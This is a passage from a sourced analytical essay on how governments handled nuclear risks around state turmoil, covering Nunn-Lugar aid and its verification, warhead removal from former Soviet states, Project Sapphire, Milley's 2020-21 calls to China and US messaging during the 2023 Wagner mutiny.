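In 1989 the United States faced no other great power that the Soviet Union could help it against, so the theory predicts that it would exploit Soviet weakness. Shifrinson argues that American policy was cautious at first, because Soviet forces in Europe were still strong, and became much harsher once the revolutions in Eastern Europe had undermined their position. From January to October 1990, he argues, the administration pushed Germany into NATO, hurried Soviet troops out and blocked a new European security body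 that might have preserved Soviet influence. Bush also refused Gorbachev a loan of $15-20 billion. By March 1990, American officials were considering how to extend NATO further into Eastern Europe.

Shifrinson's reviewers mostly found his evidence on Germany impressive. Larson, the least convinced, points out that many of his documents are memoranda by junior officials, which do not necessarily show what Bush and Baker wanted. Drawing on Zelikow and Rice, she argues that people in the two German states drove reunification, and that Moscow still had more than 400,000 troops in East Germany in early 1990. NATO did not decide to admit Eastern European countries until Bill Clinton was president. Zelikow and Rice helped make the policy they defend, but the troop numbers and the date of the NATO decision do not depend on their account.

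Another reviewer, Stacie Goddard, accepts Shifrinson's account of Germany but finds his categories hard to apply. They are hard to apply to the American case too. Keeping Germany in NATO reduced Soviet power, but Bush would also have wanted it in order to preserve the alliance and reassure Germany's neighbours, so the policy by itself doesn't show whether he meant to weaken Moscow.

The events of 1991 are a harder test of Shifrinson's theory. Soviet forces were in worse condition than in 1990, so American policy should have become harsher or at least stayed as harsh. Shifrinson says that it became milder, as Bush backed Gorbachev over Yeltsin and tried to prevent a disorderly collapse. One explanation, which the reviewer William Wohlforth draws from the book, is that Moscow could still use force effectively close to home. But a fourth reviewer, Jeffrey Taliaferro, emphasises Bush's concern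 for the safety of the nuclear arsenal. If that was the main reason, Bush held back because he feared that nobody would control the Soviet Union's weapons, rather than because of its strength. Shifrinson's theory, which is based on usefulness and military power, largely leaves out this fear.

The evidence fits a narrower version of Shifrinson's claim. The United States exploited Soviet weakness in Germany, where it could gain a great deal without making the Soviet state much more likely to break up. It was far more careful inside the Soviet Union, where the same approach might have left nuclear weapons divided among rival governments. In November 1991, Congress voted money to help secure those weapons.

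The reviewers draw different lessons for future policy. Wohlforth takes the theory to imply that a state should weaken a declining rival when it can do so safely. Taliaferro doubts that the gains last, since pushing the Soviet Union out of the ranks of the great powers in 1990 could not keep Russia weak forever. He traces some of Russia's later hostility to resentment over how the Cold War ended, though he does not think the United States caused it. Larson suggests giving a declining rival respect and a share in leadership, which she thinks takes fewer resources than propping up its power and makes revenge less likely.

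## Securing Soviet weapons and employing weapons scientists after 1991

In November 1991, Congress funded a programme that outlasted the Soviet Union by more than twenty years. Its official name was Cooperative Threat Reduction, but it is usually called Nunn-Lugar after Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the senators who proposed it after the August coup. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* quotes Nunn's warning that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction or the greatest proliferation of nuclear weapons in history.

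### What the 1991 law paid for

President Bush signed the U.S. Congress's *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* on 12 December 1991, four days after the agreement to dissolve the Soviet Union. The law named three dangers: the republics might divide the Soviet weapons among themselves unsafely, someone might steal, sell or use them, and weapons or know-how might leave Soviet territory. It let the president take up to $400 million from the existing defence budget.

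A government could receive help in destroying weapons only if the US president certified that it was "committed to" spending substantial sums of its own on the work, forgoing military modernisation beyond legitimate defence needs, keeping material from old warheads out of new ones, helping Americans verify the destruction, obeying arms control agreements and respecting human rights. Because the certification required only a commitment, a government could qualify before it had destroyed any weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* reports that Congress later also argued over the president's power to waive the certification.

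The Nunn-Lugar programme started slowly. In July 1992 the GAO, which audits for the U.S. Congress, reported that officials had not yet assigned most of the $400 million to specific projects, so a lack of money was not the problem (*Russian Nuclear Weapons*, 1992). Congress still doubled the ceiling to $800 million. *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf, 2002) puts later funding at about $300-400 million a year.

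At first the money mostly bought equipment such as cranes, trucks, railcars and tools for cutting up missiles. By the mid-1990s the recipients said they could no longer afford to do the work themselves, so the Pentagon hired American companies to run it. According to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001), equipment fell from 45% of the aid in 1994 to less than 1% in 2000. Contracts in the recipient countries had fixed prices, and the Pentagon paid only after an American official had accepted the work. Russia therefore got submarines dismantled and fences built, but very little cash that it could spend on something else.

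### What American inspectors could see

Programme managers visited sites often to watch the work. Separate audit teams counted the equipment, but they had to give 30 days' notice and could visit each project at most three times a year. Intelligence agencies supplied further information. GAO judged that these methods together accounted for at least 95% of the aid by value.

Most of the remaining equipment was at sites that Americans could not enter, above all Russia's warhead stores. The two governments agreed to check it through photographs. An audit team gave Russian officials a camera, film and an identifying label that had to appear in every picture. The Russians photographed the equipment inside the store and brought the pictures back to the team, which compared them with its inventory. In one picture from January 2001, the label is taped to a container for transporting warheads. The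 label made it hard to pass off an old photograph as a new one, but the pictures could not show what the Russians did with the equipment afterward. Russia also brought American-supplied railcars to other locations so that Americans could inspect them.

From 1999 Russia also turned audit teams away from sites where it destroyed missiles and bombers or stored fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. The Pentagon considered this a breach of Russia's obligations. But programme managers could usually still visit these sites, which suggests that Russia objected more to the terms of the audits than to Americans seeing the work.

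The 95% figure is a share of the money and does not measure the share of Russia's warheads that were safe. An auditor could confirm that a depot had its American fire engine without learning how many warheads the depot held. GAO also complained that auditors only counted equipment and did not assess whether projects were achieving anything. In Ukraine, a programme manager recorded seeing 16 of the programme's 33 dump trucks at one site, and an audit team saw 17 at the same site two months later.

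### What the official totals count

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives totals as of the end of May 2013, just before the main agreement with Russia expired.

| Item | Stock around 1994 | Total by May 2013 | Share of 1994 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
| Land-based long-range missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
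| Silos for those missiles eliminated | 831 | 498 | 60% |
| Mobile launchers for those missiles destroyed | 442 | 197 | 45% |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 74% |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 69% |

The agency itself reported 82% for warheads, because it compared the total with a target for 2018 rather than with the original stock.

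The figures for missiles, silos and submarines count objects that workers cut up or blew up, which satellites and treaty inspectors could check. The warhead figure is less informative. An earlier scorecard from Lugar's office, *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, describes the warheads as strategic, so the total leaves out the tactical weapons that Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to cut in the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. "Deactivated" usually means that a warhead has come off its missile or bomber. Russia might then have dismantled or stored it, and Americans were not allowed to watch.

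The totals also do not show what the aid caused. The START treaty already required Russia to cut its missiles and bombers, and many were near the end of their service lives. The aid probably had more effect on how soon and how safely Russia destroyed them than on whether it did.

Progress on fissile material is harder to measure. By 2003, according to GAO, American-funded security systems protected 32% of Russia's weapons-usable material. Four years later, GAO noted that the Department of Energy called a building "secured" once it had limited improvements, even if more were planned. Russia still refused access to two sites with vast amounts of material. Work at the warhead depots went better. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reports that the two American departments spent about $920 million securing warheads at 62 sites and in transit.

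Nuclear material needed securing because thieves were taking it. In *Beyond Crises*, Bunn lists 18 cases between 1993 and 2007 in which governments confirmed the theft or loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. He notes that the known thefts involved material rather than weapons, and argues that none happened amid political turmoil. That depends on what counts as turmoil, since ten of the 18 cases, including the three largest, date from 1993 to 1995, when Russia was poor and its guards and scientists often went unpaid. Complacency, which Bunn blames for most weak security, is part of the explanation, but the Soviet collapse probably made its consequences worse.

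### Removing the warheads from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

When the Soviet Union dissolved, Ukraine had roughly 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus about 80. Moscow kept the launch codes, but the new governments controlled the land around the missiles. Tactical weapons went to Russia first, by May 1992, though Ukraine interrupted these shipments for a time. One cause Sokolski and Tertrais mention is that a communication error sent officers in Ukraine an order to swear loyalty to Russia. Ukraine later commissioned a study of whether it could bypass the launch codes.

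In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus took over the Soviet Union's obligations under START. The last three also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan did so by early 1994. Ukraine's parliament hesitated because many members feared Russia and thought Ukraine should be paid for the uranium in the warheads. In November 1993, the parliament approved START with so many conditions that Ukraine would have kept more than half of the warheads.

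The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed a trilateral statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994 on removing nuclear warheads from Ukraine. Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months. In the same period, Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb. The United States would advance Russia $60 million towards the cost and give Ukraine at least $175 million in Nunn-Lugar aid. The first exchange was small enough that Russia or Ukraine could stop if the other cheated, and each could count what it received.

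Ukraine also wanted protection. On 5 December 1994, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its independence and borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They agreed to consult if questions arose about these promises, but none promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a military commitment. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same day. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November.

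### Project Sapphire

In 1993 the director of a metal plant at Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, let an American diplomat know that he had a stock of highly enriched uranium. The Soviet navy had planned to use it as submarine fuel but abandoned the project. About 600 kilograms, enough for some two dozen bombs, was stored in a poorly secured warehouse.

Early in 1994 an American engineer took samples at the plant, and tests showed that the uranium was about 90% enriched, enough for use in weapons. President Nursultan Nazarbayev agreed to give up the uranium. The American government told Russia, which did not object. In October a team of 31 Americans arrived in secret and spent about six weeks weighing the material and repacking it into 448 shipping containers. Three large transport aircraft then flew it to Delaware, and trucks took it to secure storage in Tennessee. The American government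 announced the operation only when the uranium was safe. Kazakhstan received compensation reportedly worth about $25 million, partly in equipment.

Sapphire was much easier to verify than the work at Russian depots because, once the uranium had gone, nobody had to check whether Kazakh guards were doing their jobs. But it depended on a single owner who wanted to be rid of the material, and Russia was never going to let Americans fly its stockpile out of the country.

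### Paying weapons scientists to stay

Thousands of Soviet weapons scientists had lost most of their income. In late 1992 Russian police stopped dozens of missile specialists and their relatives at a Moscow airport as they tried to leave for North Korea. That November the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center, but the Russian parliament delayed the agreement and the centre did not open until March 1994.

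Scientists proposed civilian projects, their own government approved them, and a foreign government chose which to fund. Former weapons scientists normally had to make up at least half of each team. The centre paid them directly and tax-free, so that institute directors and tax officials could not take a share. It paid people to stay where they were, unlike a competitor that recruits researchers away from a struggling AI lab. By its own count, the centre supported more than 70,000 scientists in about twenty years.

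The best evidence on whether this worked comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, which the political scientist Deborah Yarsike Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About one in five said they would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea. Those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. This is encouraging but inconclusive, because the grants were not assigned at random and the recipients may already have preferred to work with the West. Scientists who said they would consider such a job also might not have taken one.

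There are few confirmed cases of Russian bomb designers selling their skills. This could mean that the grants worked, Russian security services watched the scientists closely, or most of them never wanted to leave. The money also reached people who posed little risk. Congressional auditors later examined 97 projects in a similar Department of Energy scheme and found that more than half of the scientists it paid claimed no weapons experience. Many of the science centre's grants were for part-time work, so a recipient could design weapons for Russia during the rest of the year.

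### Whether the aid paid for Russian arms

Critics in Congress objected that every dollar of American aid for scrapping old missiles freed a Russian dollar for new ones. The amount freed depends on how much Russia would have spent on scrapping without the aid. If scrapping a submarine costs $10 million and Russia would have spent $4 million of that itself, then $10 million in American aid frees $4 million for other purposes, and the remaining $6 million pays for work that would not have happened otherwise.

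Without American money, Russia would probably have spent little on securing its weapons material in the 1990s. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that Russia did not pay its agreed share of $275 million for the fissile material storage site at Mayak, in the Urals, and that by January 2003 the United States planned to spend $385 million on it. This suggests that the United States was mostly paying for something Russia would not have bought for itself, though critics could also fairly call it a broken promise by Russia.

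The objection became stronger as oil revenue restored Russia's finances. By 2012 Russia could afford much of the work, and its officials did not want American contractors at sensitive military sites, according to the Congressional Research Service. The main agreement lapsed in June 2013. Work on nuclear material continued under another arrangement until late 2014, when Russia refused further help securing it. Russia left the science centre in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

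### Ukraine's failed assurances

In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, and in February 2022 it invaded the whole country. Both actions broke the Budapest Memorandum. In March 2014 President Vladimir Putin suggested that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, it was a new state with which Russia had signed no agreements. By that reasoning, a country would lose its security assurances just when it became unstable.

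The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons because no promise from Moscow would protect it. Russia's later invasion makes his warning look prescient. Defenders of the 1994 agreement to give them up reply that Ukraine had missiles on its soil but no usable deterrent. It would have had to replace Russia's launch controls and learn to maintain the warheads, at great expense during an economic collapse. Western governments would have withheld aid, and Russia might have attacked before the weapons were ready.

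This reply is persuasive about the years immediately after independence, when trying to take control of the warheads might have started the war that Ukraine feared. It is less persuasive about the terms. The fuel and the warheads changed hands within months, and each side could check that the other was delivering. But Ukraine gave up the warheads for good in return for a promise that Russia could break at any time, with no agreed penalty. Russia had good reason to keep that promise while it was weak and needed Western money, but by 2014 it needed neither American aid nor Ukraine's cooperation. Britain and the United States did impose sanctions and later sent arms, though the memorandum required neither.

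### Algeria in 1961 and China's Cultural Revolution

Nunn-Lugar aid required the host's agreement, and the 1991 law recorded that Gorbachev had asked for help. In two earlier nuclear scares, nobody asked.

In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria, while French scientists in the Sahara were preparing a nuclear test. Tertrais, in Sokolski and Tertrais, recounts that General Maurice Challe, one of the rebels, telephoned the commander of the test and asked him to keep the "little bomb" for them instead of detonating it. De Gaulle ordered the test brought forward, and the scientists set off the device on 25 April, hours after the coup had failed. Bunn notes that the nuclear core had crossed the desert in a deux chevaux, a small Citroën. The device yielded only about a kiloton, far less than planned. Tertrais thinks de Gaulle mainly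 wanted to show who was in charge, and that the rebels never came close to having a usable bomb. He found no evidence that the US government knew about these events at the time, so it could hardly have helped.

The Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies within the Communist Party, reached China's nuclear programme in 1966, when China was on bad terms with both superpowers. Mark Stokes describes in the same book how staff at the main weapons factory split into rival factions. In October 1966, the missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas, and the warhead exploded at the test range. Troops killed 169 civilians in the factory's province in February 1967, and the army took control of the factory in March.

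Soon afterwards China began moving its central warhead store to tunnels in the Qinling mountains, deep in the interior. Stokes suggests that the leaders may have wanted the warheads farther from the unrest. They may also have feared a Soviet attack, since the two countries were close to war by 1969.

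## Messages between nuclear powers during the American crisis of 2020-21 and the Wagner mutiny of 2023

The programmes that secured Soviet weapons took years to set up. In a crisis that lasts only days or weeks, governments have little to offer each other except messages, which can come from the government in turmoil or from an outsider. In late 2020, Chinese officials feared that Donald Trump would start a conflict with China to help himself win an election, and America's most senior general told them that no attack was coming. When a private army mutinied in Russia in June 2023, the United States told the Russian government that it had played no part in the mutiny.

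### Why China feared an attack

As chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley was the president's principal military adviser. The chairman commands no forces but passes messages between the president, the defence secretary and the commanders. In September 2021, Milley gave the Senate a memorandum, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, that recounts, with dates, his dealings with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

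Relations worsened through the summer of 2020. In July the State Department ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, and China ordered the United States to close its consulate in Chengdu. In August the American health secretary visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Chinese scholars began to warn that Trump would provoke a conflict to win the November election. PLA officials said in September that China's leaders were worried about such a plot, and by mid-October the PLA had accused the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea. On 21 October foreign media claimed that all five of the PLA's regional commands were on high alert.

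Milley told senators at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021) that "concerning intelligence" prompted his calls to China, but he offered to discuss it in detail only in a classified session, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable it was. China also had a reason to exaggerate its fear, because it wanted American ships and bombers to stay away from its coast.

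Some evidence suggests the fear was real. According to an unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *China feared US was trying to provoke a reaction*, Beijing told its troops in the South China Sea that August not to fire the first shot. The newspaper also cites a Chinese think tank's count of at least 17 American bomber flights near the southern coast in 2020, about a third more than in earlier years. Zhou Chenming, a military researcher in Beijing, said the PLA could respond only by raising its readiness. American analysts could have seen that as preparation for an attack.

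### The calls of October and January

On 22 October Mark Esper, the defence secretary, told Milley to contact General Li Zuocheng, who headed the PLA's Joint Staff Department. Milley and Li spoke over a secure video link, and Milley's staff had to arrange each call through the American defence attaché in Beijing, which took days or weeks. The two men had already spoken twice, in December 2019, when they agreed to talk every three months, and in April 2020.

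Other officials were also sending messages to Beijing. The Pentagon official responsible for China spoke to his counterpart on 20 October, and the two sides discussed crisis communications on 28 and 29 October. On 29 October a PLA spokesperson said publicly that Esper, the civilian head of the Pentagon, had assured China that the United States had no plans to start a military crisis. Beijing had therefore heard from Esper before it heard from Milley.

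Milley spoke to Li on 30 October, four days before the election, with eight other people sitting in on the American side. He testified that he told Li to stay calm and said the United States was not going to attack. He reported on the conversation within half an hour of its end.

Two days later, Milley told his staff to arrange another call before 20 November. Trump dismissed Esper on 9 November, and Milley's timeline shows no further call that year. In mid-December the PLA refused to attend a regular meeting on safety at sea. On 31 December it asked for a call with Milley on 8 or 15 January.

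On 4 January 2021 the two sides confirmed that the January call would take place on the 8th. On 6 January Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's victory. People often describe the call as a response to this riot, but the riot only gave Li another reason to worry. Eleven people joined Milley this time. Afterwards he informed Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, and Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, and briefed Christopher Miller, the acting defence secretary.

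### How the book *Peril* differs from Milley's testimony

Most Americans first learned of the calls through *Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, two weeks before Milley testified. The table's left-hand account comes from the Los Angeles Times article *Top U.S. general feared Trump could order China strike in final days*. The memorandum contains almost nothing about what the two generals said to each other, so Milley's version comes from his testimony.

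| Subject | *Peril* | Milley's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Warning China of an attack | He promised Li: "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time" | He told Li that tensions would build before any war, that many officials would be calling each other, and that "I will probably give you a call" |
| Trump's intentions | He feared what Trump might do and thought that his mental state had declined | He was certain that Trump did not intend to attack China, and was not qualified to judge his mental health |
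| Orders to launch nuclear weapons | He asked senior officers to swear an "oath" to involve him | He held a short meeting with his staff to go over the existing procedures |

Milley gave his wording of the warning to the U.S. House of Representatives on 29 September. It is close to the book's wording, but in the book Milley promises to reveal an American plan. In his own account, he was predicting how a crisis would develop, to show Li that a war could hardly come as a surprise. A transcript would settle the matter, and House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) had asked the Pentagon for one. Without it, both versions need some caution, because Milley was defending his job when he testified and Woodward and Costa relied heavily on unnamed sources.

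The disagreement about Trump matters more for judging how well the calls worked as reassurance. Li could not tell whether Milley knew that Trump would not attack or was giving his best guess about a president he could not control. Turmoil gives a government more need to reassure its rivals, but it also leaves officials less able to make promises on the government's behalf. Li therefore also had to consider how far to trust a general's word when the president was disputing an election and had just dismissed the defence secretary who authorised the October call.

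### Whether the calls calmed Beijing

A Chinese military source told the South China Morning Post that the October call did not end Beijing's fears. In November an American admiral, Michael Studeman, visited Taiwan unannounced, and Taiwanese media then reported that Pompeo and the ambassador to the United Nations, Kelly Craft, planned to go too. The source said the PLA wanted to know whether people in the Pentagon were supporting a plot by Trump. The PLA complained to American attachés in Beijing, and Li's subordinates sent a messenger to stay in touch with the American consulate in Hong Kong. Zhou added that the PLA had regarded Esper as reliable and was frustrated at having to deal with five American defence chiefs in four years.

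The same source pointed out that after the January call, Craft's aircraft did not land in Taipei and Pompeo did not visit. This would have meant more to Beijing than Milley's words, because the United States was giving up something it had planned. But the State Department said it had cancelled the travel because of the change of administration, and on 9 January, the day after Milley's call, Pompeo lifted long-standing limits on official contacts with Taiwan. The source may have credited the call with a decision that American diplomats made for other reasons.

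Milley's timeline ends on 30 January with reports that the PLA was lowering its readiness, three weeks after the call but only ten days after Trump left office. If Beijing feared Trump in particular, it would have relaxed at about that time even without Milley's call. The best evidence that the calls were useful is that the PLA asked for the second one. It may have wanted to complain about Taiwan as well as hear another assurance, but it evidently valued talking to Milley.

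### Objections to the calls

Some of Milley's critics thought he had weakened deterrence. House Oversight Committee Republicans wrote that the reported calls raised concerns about America's ability to counter threats from China. Republican Representative Vicky Hartzler told Milley that he should resign for saying he would call Li. Milley replied that he would never tip off an enemy about an actual plan, and that he was trying to calm a heavily armed adversary who wrongly expected an attack. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways as Austin, Milley Testify to House on Biden’s Afghanistan Exit* quotes another version of what he told Li, a guarantee that Trump would not launch a surprise attack.

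The strength of this objection depends on which account of the call is right. Telling China that the United States will not attack without provocation does not weaken the threat to respond to Chinese aggression. It may even strengthen it because, as Schelling argued, a threat deters only someone who believes that restraint will keep him safe. A promise to warn China before any attack would be much harder to defend, since the United States might need surprise in a war that China had started.

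Others accused Milley of evading civilian control. A letter released by the Office of Rep. Cline alleged that he had blatantly disregarded civilian control and requested a formal military investigation. Trump called him treasonous and complained that he "never told me about calls being made to China", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. Army Gen. Milley defends calls to Chinese* (2021). Washington Examiner's *GOP lawmaker confronts Milley on China call* reported that Mike Turner, another House Republican, listed former officials who had allegedly not known about the call.

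Milley replied that Pentagon guidance told him to keep in regular contact with the PLA, that Esper had directed the October call, and that Miller's office had helped to arrange the January one. Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official who had managed relations with China, thought the memorandum showed that Milley had followed the rules. This largely answers the charge that he was conducting a private foreign policy, but it doesn't show that the president approved. In his opening statement to the Senate, Milley named the people he had told about the January call, and Trump was not among them. A president may sometimes want a rival to be unsure what he will do, and an officer who removes that doubt without asking him has changed the president's policy, even if the officer is right about the danger.

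### What Western governments did during the mutiny

Yevgeny Prigozhin ran Wagner, a private army that fought for Russia in Ukraine, and had feuded for months with Russia's military leaders. On 23 June 2023 he accused them of attacking a Wagner camp and vowed to retaliate. His men seized the headquarters of Russia's Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don and drove hundreds of kilometres towards Moscow. They turned back on 24 June after Prigozhin made a deal with the help of Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus.

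American officials held emergency meetings on Friday night. The speed of events had caught them off guard, sources told CNN in KSL NewsRadio's *US and western officials caught off guard by Prigozhin’s escalation in Russia* (2023). But American newspapers reported that weekend that intelligence agencies had seen signs since mid-June that Prigozhin was planning to use force, and had briefed senior officials and some members of Congress. Nobody is known to have told President Vladimir Putin. Bush had passed on a warning to Gorbachev in 1991, but he wanted Gorbachev to stay in power, while Biden was arming Ukraine, which Putin had invaded. Officials also reportedly feared that Putin would use a warning to accuse them of organising a coup.

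On Saturday the American ambassador in Moscow, Lynne Tracy, contacted Russian officials, and other American officials contacted the Russian embassy in Washington, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Ambassador Told Russia Washington 'Not Involved' in Unrest* (2023). Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesman, said they told Russia that it had to protect American diplomats and that the mutiny was an internal Russian affair in which the United States was not and would not be involved, according to allAfrica's *Department Press Briefing* (2023). Later that week William Burns, the director of the CIA, telephoned Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, to say that the United States had no role in the mutiny. The call was reportedly the highest-level contact between the two governments since the mutiny, according to MalaysiaNow's *CIA director called Kremlin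 to assure US had no role* (2023).

The Moscow Times' *Russian Spy Chief Confirms Call With CIA Counterpart* (2023) reported that Naryshkin confirmed the call on 12 July but told the state news agency TASS that the mutiny was a "pretext" for it and that the two men had mainly discussed Ukraine. He may have wanted to make the mutiny look unimportant. The two accounts are also compatible, because Burns could have given the reassurance briefly and had other business to raise.

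Biden also spoke to allied leaders by video over the weekend, and they all wanted to give Putin "no excuse to blame this on the West" (Kim, Madhani and Knickmeyer, 2023, *Biden denies any U.S. or NATO involvement in Wagner rebellion*). Western governments urged Ukraine not to strike inside Russia while the mutiny lasted, though it could exploit the confusion on its own territory. An unnamed official summarized the advice to Kyiv as "don't rock the boat" (Khalilova, 2023, *CNN*).

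None of this reduced Western support for Ukraine. Biden told Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that American backing would continue whatever happened in Russia. On Monday, officials said the Pentagon was about to announce up to $500 million in more military aid. Miller said the events only reinforced the need to support Ukraine, according to CNN's *State Department Addresses 36-Hour Revolt In Russia* (2023). Washington was trying to separate its war policy, which openly aimed to defeat Putin's army in Ukraine, from the question of who ruled in Moscow, though a suspicious Russian official might not have seen much difference between the two.

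Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, said on 25 June 2023 that the United States had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture and had not changed its own. The head of Ukrainian military intelligence later claimed that Wagner fighters had reached a nuclear storage site near Voronezh, on the route to Moscow. The White House said it could not corroborate the claim and had seen no sign that any weapons were at risk.

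### How Putin described the West's role

Putin spoke to the country on the morning of 24 June, while Wagner held Rostov. In the speech, which Meduza translated as *We're faced with a betrayal* (2023), he said the West's whole military, economic and propaganda machine was working against Russia. He compared the mutiny to 1917, when, as he told it, political intrigue robbed Russia of victory in the First World War and foreign forces then tore the country apart. But he blamed the mutiny itself on "excessive ambition and vested interests" at home.

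Two days later, after Washington's first messages, Putin told Russians that Ukraine's leaders and their Western patrons had wanted Russian soldiers to kill each other but had miscalculated, according to Meduza's *We know the vast majority of Wagner fighters are patriots* (2023). He accused the West of hoping to benefit from the mutiny, not of planning it. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, left that possibility open, saying that the security services were investigating whether Western intelligence had been involved.

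American reassurance is one possible reason why Putin stopped short of blaming the West for the mutiny, but he had other reasons too. In the same speech he called most Wagner fighters patriots and offered them contracts with the army, which would have been hard to justify if he had also said they were acting for the CIA. Blaming a foreign plot would also have meant admitting that Western spies had recruited one of his own protégés. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, said that Putin had often alleged secret American involvement in protests and uprisings to reduce support for them among Russians. A clear public denial from Washington could make that harder even if Putin never believed it.

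### Why a denial is cheap and what could support it

A government would deny involvement whether or not it was involved, so a denial is no evidence either way. If Russian intelligence thought there was a 20% chance that the West was involved in the mutiny, its estimate would still be 20% after a denial.

Asking Ukraine to hold its fire is more informative, because a government that wanted the mutiny to succeed would have been giving up a chance to help it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 100 governments in this position are guilty, and that 80% of innocent governments would make the request but only 40% of guilty ones would, to hide their involvement. Then 64 innocent governments and 8 guilty ones would make it, so a Russian analyst who learned of the request should lower his estimate of guilt from 20% to 8 in 72, or about 11%. In 2023 timing limited the effect, because TASS reported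 the request on 27 June, three days after the mutiny ended. Until then, unless Russian spies had learned of the request, Moscow could have seen only whether Ukraine attacked.

How officials deliver a denial can also make it more believable. Burns and Naryshkin had already met in Ankara in November 2022, when Burns warned Russia against using nuclear weapons. If Russia had later caught Burns lying about Wagner, he would have found it harder to use the same channel for a nuclear warning. American officials also helped their case by saying the same thing in private and in public. The Pentagon's *Ryder Says Wagner Security Situation Purely an Internal Russian Matter* matched what Tracy had told Russian officials. A mismatch would have suggested that they were misleading one audience, though officials who coordinate a lie can also keep their statements consistent.

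The absence of any change in American forces is weak evidence that the United States was not involved in the mutiny, because a government can secretly pay a mutineer without moving a single ship. It is much better evidence that the United States was not about to attack, since an attack on a nuclear power would take preparations that satellites and spies might detect. A leader fighting for control of his country may need this second assurance more urgently, because he can investigate who paid the mutineers later but may have only hours to decide whether an attack is coming.

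By this standard, the American message to China in 2020 was less convincing than the one to Russia in 2023. Milley told Li that no attack was coming, but American bombers were flying near China more often than in previous years. According to *Peril*, he tried to reduce the mismatch by advising the admiral in charge of the region to postpone some upcoming exercises.

Neither case shows that the messages prevented a war, because nobody knows whether there would have been one without them. If the source who described the order is right, China had told its forces two months before Milley's October call not to shoot first. Wagner's mutiny lasted about a day and ended because of a deal between Russians and the president of Belarus, several days before Burns telephoned Naryshkin. Historians would need Chinese and Russian records to find out whether either government came close to acting on its fears.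 The messages took little effort to send, so they would have been worth sending even if they had only a small chance of preventing a mistake. Their main drawback was the political criticism Milley faced at home.

### Advice on the next change of leader in Russia

*Leadership Change in Russia*, a report by Fix and Snegovaya for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, advises governments on how to prepare for Putin's departure. Fix and Snegovaya wrote it between Prigozhin's death in August 2023 and the Russian election of March 2024, so they did not foresee Trump's return to office in 2025. Their advice assumes an American government committed to working closely with its allies to arm Ukraine.

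Fix and Snegovaya expect Putin's successor to come from within the existing system and describe three possible outcomes. A hardliner like Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union from 1982 to 1984, might escalate the war. A more cautious autocrat, as Khrushchev was at first, might offer limited concessions in return for economic relief. In the third outcome, the central government might lose control of the regions and perhaps of some nuclear weapons. Judging by past successions, they consider the Khrushchev type the most likely. They warn that outsiders will find it hard to tell in real time which kind of leader has taken over.

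They think Washington could stay out completely, try to influence Russian elites from a distance, or intervene directly. They reject direct intervention as dangerous and illegitimate, and also reject staying out, which is roughly what Biden's officials promised during the mutiny. They recommend "indirect messaging", or publicly describing the benefits a less hostile Russia could expect, in the hope of helping a Khrushchev-type leader win. They admit that Russia might call this meddling, but point out that it has accused the United States of meddling even when Washington stayed out.

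The accusation will be easier to believe if Washington has been openly trying to shape the succession, even though Russian leaders may make it anyway. American officials could also no longer truthfully deny involvement. The approach also requires outsiders to know whom they are helping, which American planners in 1953 did not. An offer open to any successor who changes policy would be safer, and Fix and Snegovaya move toward this when they discuss sanctions. They want relief to depend on actions rather than softer language, and sanctions to return automatically if Russia breaks its side of the deal.

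If American officials plan for Putin's succession alone and in secret, Russia has less reason to suspect a plot, but the allies may disagree about what to do once a succession has begun. Fix and Snegovaya prefer joint planning and exercises with allies, because some governments might rush to make a deal with a new leader while others refuse to talk to him. But the more governments take part, the more likely Moscow is to hear of the plans and take them as evidence that the West is trying to bring Putin down.

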